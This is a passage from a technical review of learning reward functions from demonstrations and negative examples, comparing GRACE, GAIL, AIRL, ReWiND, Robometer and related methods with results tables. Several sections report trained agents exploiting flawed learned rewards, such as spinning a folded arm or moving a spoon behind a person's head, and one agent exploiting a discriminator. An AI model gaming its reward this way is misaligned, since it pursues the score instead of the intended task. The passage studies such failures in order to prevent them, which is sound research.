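| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean of all 20 levels | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

GRACE did at least as well as the true reward on 16 levels. It beat GAIL on 16 of the 20 levels and tied on the other four. However, the two methods differed in their inputs as well as in the number of trajectories. GAIL's reward came from a vision-language model that had to interpret images, whereas GRACE's programs read the type and colour of every object directly from the grid.

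GRACE could beat the true reward because its programs also reward partial progress, such as moving closer to the target. An agent's success rate therefore depends on both whether the reward describes the right task and how easy it is to learn from.

The clearest failure is on OpenMatchingDoor, where the agent has to find a key and open the door of the same colour. GRACE's reward made no errors on this level's held-out trajectories, yet agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. Sapora and colleagues don't explain the gap. The inferred reward may favour something other than opening the matching door, or it may specify the task correctly but give the agent too little guidance.

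On SortColors, training on the true reward failed too, so the agents' results can't show whether GRACE's program was right. Only the code shows that some proposed programs ignored where the agent dropped the balls. On OpenTwoDoors, the agents in the table succeeded every time, even though GRACE had often proposed programs that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors.

Sapora and colleagues write that "a relevant negative trajectory" would easily fix such errors, as would treating everything the learner does as negative, but they report no test of either remedy. The first is plausible because a program that ignores the order gives full reward to a trajectory that opens the right doors in the wrong order, so the search could show this mistake to the language model. Someone has to know which mistake to demonstrate, though, and readable code helps because a reader can notice that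 the program never checks the order.

One tested repair needs no new negatives. An early OpenTwoDoors reward was correct, but agents trained on it got stuck. The language model then received whole expert trajectories, with the reward at each step, and rewrote the reward program so that the reward rose steadily. Agents trained on the new version learned faster and succeeded more often. A stuck agent is easy to notice because it earns little inferred reward, but an agent that exploits a wrong reward earns plenty of it, so only a separate measure of success would reveal the problem.

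The phone results provide little evidence about the quality of GRACE's reward. On three clock tasks, agents trained on it performed similarly to agents trained on the true reward, but the plotted success rates range only from about 0.68 to 0.72, so even the true reward evidently improved the agents very little.

For the simulated robots in MuJoCo, the table gives each method's average return over five runs as a percentage of the return from training on the true reward. GAIL and AIRL each had 200 expert trajectories.

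| Robot | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| Walker | 77% | 83% | 74% | 79% |
| Ant | 91% | 98% | 88% | 69% |
| Humanoid | 90% | 92% | 101% | 101% |

On Walker, GRACE's returns had standard deviations across runs of more than a quarter of the average. GAIL and AIRL both beat GRACE on Humanoid. Humanoid's states are long lists of numbers, which Sapora and colleagues suspect the language model can't analyse well. All three methods used learner-generated trajectories as negatives here, and GRACE added them ten times, so the table can't show whether random trajectories alone would have produced a usable reward.

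### Accurate rewards that train bad agents

GRACE's result on OpenMatchingDoor is one case of a problem that *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues, studies systematically on three simulated robot tasks. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert's actions, producing trajectories that ranged from skilled to nearly random. They paired the trajectories, used the true reward to label the better one in each pair, and trained a neural network on 52,326 pairs with the same formula as T-REX. They then compared agents trained on the network's reward with agents trained on the true one.

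| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the successful agent did (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task). The fault therefore lay in the learned reward, which overvalued the behaviour these agents had found, and not in the training algorithm.

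In the reaching task, that behaviour was to fold the arm and spin. Fast joint movement correlated slightly with success in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The agent spun far faster than any arm in the data, so even this small weight produced a large reward. The network correctly ranked folded arms below successful reaches, but its training data contained no examples of a folded arm spinning.

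In the feeding task, nearly every trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Moving the spoon past the mouth makes the signed difference negative, so the agent got even more reward by taking the spoon behind the person's head. One negative trajectory that showed this would have contradicted the learned reward, but noisy versions of an expert rarely produce one.

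The lower-ranked trajectories in this study closely resemble the random negatives that GRACE uses, and the network had far more of them. The extra data didn't expose the mistakes because it contained little or none of the behaviour that would have revealed them.

Even comparing the learned reward with the true one can mislead if the comparison uses the wrong states. Tien and colleagues compared them using EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. For the feeding task, they trained one network on perfect rankings and another on rankings with some mistakes. The network trained on the rankings with mistakes was closer to the true reward on the networks' training states (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that agents visited during their own training (0.164 against 0.130).

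They also tried to keep the agent near the training data by using a pretrained discriminator to penalise unfamiliar states. This didn't help, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the discriminator too. But removing joint angles and speeds from the input greatly improved the reaching agent, and adding an input that records whether the robot has scratched the itch greatly improved the scratching one. GRACE's language model can write such an input when it understands the task, which may partly explain why GRACE's programs work with so few trajectories.

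### Near-misses from the learner and from successful videos

If a trained agent exploits a mistake in the reward, its own trajectories show that mistake, so adding them to the data might repair the reward. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they collected ten trajectories from the latest agent, ranked them correctly against the old data and one another, and continued training the reward and the agent. The reward still had a low test error, and the agent still performed badly.

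This is evidence that learner-generated trajectories don't automatically repair a reward, even with correct labels. It doesn't rule out that they can, because the network had already learned the wrong reward before the first round and each round trained it only briefly.

Another approach makes near-misses from successful videos, so nobody has to collect failures. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a reward model that takes a video and a written instruction and predicts how much of the task the robot has completed. If a successful video has T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. They create negatives in two ways:

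- They pair a video with the wrong instruction and set the target to zero throughout.
- They play a successful video up to some frame and then run it backwards, so that a robot that has just grasped a cup seems to drop it.

For example, a ten-frame video might play up to frame 6 and then rewind three frames. The targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The model learns from this that the reward can go down, which successful videos alone never show.

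Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on failures, near-successes and successes from agents at different stages of training, on 17 simulated tasks that the model had not been trained on. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's ordering and the correct one, and the average difference in reward between neighbouring categories.

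| Version | Rank correlation | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Without reworded instructions | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Without videos from other robot datasets | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Rewinding made a large difference, but rewording the instructions, which adds no negatives, made a difference nearly as large. The experiment doesn't include a version without the mismatched instructions.

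Agents trained with the full method reached a typical success rate of 79% on eight new simulated tasks, about twice that of agents trained with the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. But in both settings the agents also received a bonus each time they succeeded, and on the real robot a person had to judge success. No agent was trained with the version that lacked rewound videos, so we don't know how much the rewinding contributed to these results.

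Rewound videos and mismatched instructions expose different mistakes. A rewound success at OpenTwoDoors shows a door closing again, so it doesn't expose a reward that ignores the order in which the doors are opened, but a mismatched instruction can. If an expert opens the blue door and then the red one, the trajectory is a success for that instruction and a near-miss for the instruction to open the red one first. Expert trajectories for different instructions could therefore serve as hard negatives for one another.

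Liang and colleagues, whose Robometer model combines mismatched instructions, rewound videos and real failures, tested how the failures affect trained agents. To compare how quickly agents learned, they used two new simulated tasks on which the true reward eventually leads to almost perfect success. Over five runs, agents learned faster from the reward model trained with failures than from the versions trained only on successes. Agents using the model trained with failures also needed only a quarter to a half as much practice as agents trained on the true reward, which was given only for success.

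A likely reason is that the failures increased the contrast between good and bad behaviour. In simulation, the average difference in final reward between a success and a failure was 0.11 for the model that learned only to predict progress. The difference rose to 0.22 with comparisons made from successes and to 0.46 with real failures. As in the ranking test, some of the benefit may come from the larger dataset.

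On a real robot arm, practice with Robometer's reward raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward, the model trained on successful videos with changed instructions, the success rate reached 55%. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Training on changed instructions is supposed to prevent this mistake, but it does not guarantee that the reward will reject similar failures during practice.

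Simulators can also produce failures on demand. *DenseReward* (2026) generates successes, failures and recoveries in simulation and labels the progress at every step. Training without the failures raised the reward model's average error in predicting progress from 0.081 to 0.131. This doesn't show how much worse an agent trained on this reward would perform. *RoboFailAtlas* uses more detailed labels and trains its model to predict the type of failure, the actions associated with it and whether the robot is recovering. Such labels can help identify which part of a failed trajectory was wrong.

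### More weight on the examples the reward gets wrong

A learner can also look for hard negatives in the data it already has. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Learning from Failures*. They trained several small models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to infer that reward by comparing the models' outputs before and after training. Each of the 20,000 pairs per model contains two responses to the same prompt, and the inferred reward should be higher for the trained model's response.

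For each pair, the method computes the margin

Δ = R(preferred response) − R(other response).

If Δ is below a threshold, the reward has ranked the pair wrongly or only just correctly. The method then adds a correction term to the main reward, which gives the pair extra weight and requires a clearer separation. The threshold changes during training so that the method corrects obvious errors before subtle ones, and the extra weight gradually shrinks to avoid fitting noise.

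On 10,000 comments from a separate dataset, accuracy rose from 77.0% with standard IRL to 82.5% with the new method. The new method was right and standard IRL wrong in 1,001 cases, while the reverse happened in 457. Patel and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train an original, more toxic model. The share of toxic responses fell to about 6% with the new method's reward, compared with 9% with standard IRL's reward and 4% with the true one.

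The evidence that the method recovers the true reward more faithfully is mixed. Patel and colleagues write that the version described here, which finds misjudged pairs by their margins, came closest to the true reward, but their table puts it at a distance of 0.822, further than standard maximum entropy IRL at 0.709. A version that used toxicity labels to find the misjudged responses was closer, at 0.628. So a reward can get better at separating toxic from harmless text while its values move further from the true ones.

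They also prove that demanding a larger margin on misjudged pairs leaves fewer candidate rewards. But if a reward ranks every pair correctly, multiplying it by a large enough number satisfies any margin without changing the rankings. Unless something limits the size of the reward, the larger margin mostly excludes small rewards and hardly narrows down the possible rankings. The practical gains more likely come from training more on difficult pairs.

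GRACE's rewriting prompt works similarly, since it gives the language model states that the current program scores wrongly. Neither method can find a mistake in the reward that the data don't expose. If no trajectory opens the doors in the wrong order, a reward that ignores the order makes no errors on the data.

### When a success counts as a negative

Learner-generated trajectories can supply the missing mistakes, but they become risky once the learner starts to succeed. The conference version of GRACE labels all of the learner's states as negative, so a successful learner gives the search examples of the task done well that are labeled negative.

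The earlier task with a corridor, a hazard and a goal shows the effect on an ordinary discriminator. The expert spends 30% of its steps at the goal and the random agent 2%. Suppose a learner now behaves exactly like the expert, and its trajectories join the random agent's as negatives.

| Negatives | Goal | Corridor | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 2.71 | −0.12 | −3.00 |
| Equal amounts of random and learner data | 0.63 | −0.06 | −2.35 |
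| Ten times as much learner data as random | 0.09 | −0.01 | −1.00 |

The goal still has the highest score, but its advantage has almost disappeared. If the learner does better than the expert and spends 60% of its steps at the goal, the goal's score in the last row drops to −0.60, so the reward penalises the learner for being there.

AIRL's discriminator uses the learner's action probabilities, so it can correct for a learner that succeeds. That correction assumes that the negatives come from the current learner, whereas GRACE keeps the negatives from all earlier rounds. In the MuJoCo experiments, Sapora and colleagues revised the reward only when its fitness on the new trajectories was low. Even a correct reward is revised under this rule when the learner succeeds, because it gives high values to the learner's states, which are labeled negative, and its fitness is therefore low.

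The search will then favour any program that can still separate the expert from the learner, even by a difference unrelated to the task. GRACE's Hopper program may be an example, since its comments describe several penalties only as marking values typical of the learner. The MuJoCo returns suggest the harm was limited there, but we can't measure it without a run that used other labels.

One solution is to label only the learner's failures as negative. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), a person divides a task into subgoals, such as the position where a car must start turning into a parking space. The agent has to reach each subgoal within the smallest possible number of steps plus an allowance. If it runs out of steps, the attempt becomes a negative trajectory and the person demonstrates that part of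 the task. The method then infers the reward with a neural-network version of IRLF.

In three grid worlds and a parking task with about 5,000 states, this approach generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than standard maximum entropy IRL. Pan and colleagues didn't test it without the failed attempts, so the reduction may come entirely from demonstrating only the difficult parts. Also, if the step allowance is too small, an agent that reaches the subgoal slowly is labeled a failure.

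A language model can also do the labelling. In GRACE's October 2025 preprint, the model sorts the learner's states into positive and negative, which keeps successes out of the negatives as long as the model recognises them. GPT-4o judged expert states far better from text than from images, so this protection depends heavily on the format of the data. The labels can also repeat a mistake in the reward program. If the language model leaves the order of the doors out of the program, it may also ignore the order when it labels the learner's attempts, and attempts with the wrong order would then count as successes.

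Positive-unlabelled learning, a standard technique in machine learning, avoids labelling individual attempts. It treats the learner's data as a mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of the data that comes from successes, and suppose that successes look like the expert's behaviour. If p_U is the learner's overall distribution of steps, the distribution of steps in its failures is

p_N(x) = (p_U(x) − η p_E(x)) / (1 − η).

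Suppose half of the data comes from successes that spend 30% of their steps at the goal, and half from failures that spend 2% there. Overall, 16% of steps are at the goal. Subtracting the successes' contribution gives the failures' share, (0.16 − 0.15)/0.5 = 0.02, and the goal's score returns to 2.71. ContraDICE and UNIQ likewise keep mixed data in an unlabelled set instead of counting all of it as bad.

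But η has to be known or estimated. Guessing 0.25 in this example would give a goal score of only 0.97. The right value also changes each round as the learner improves, and measuring it directly requires a way to recognise success, which is what the inferred reward was supposed to provide.
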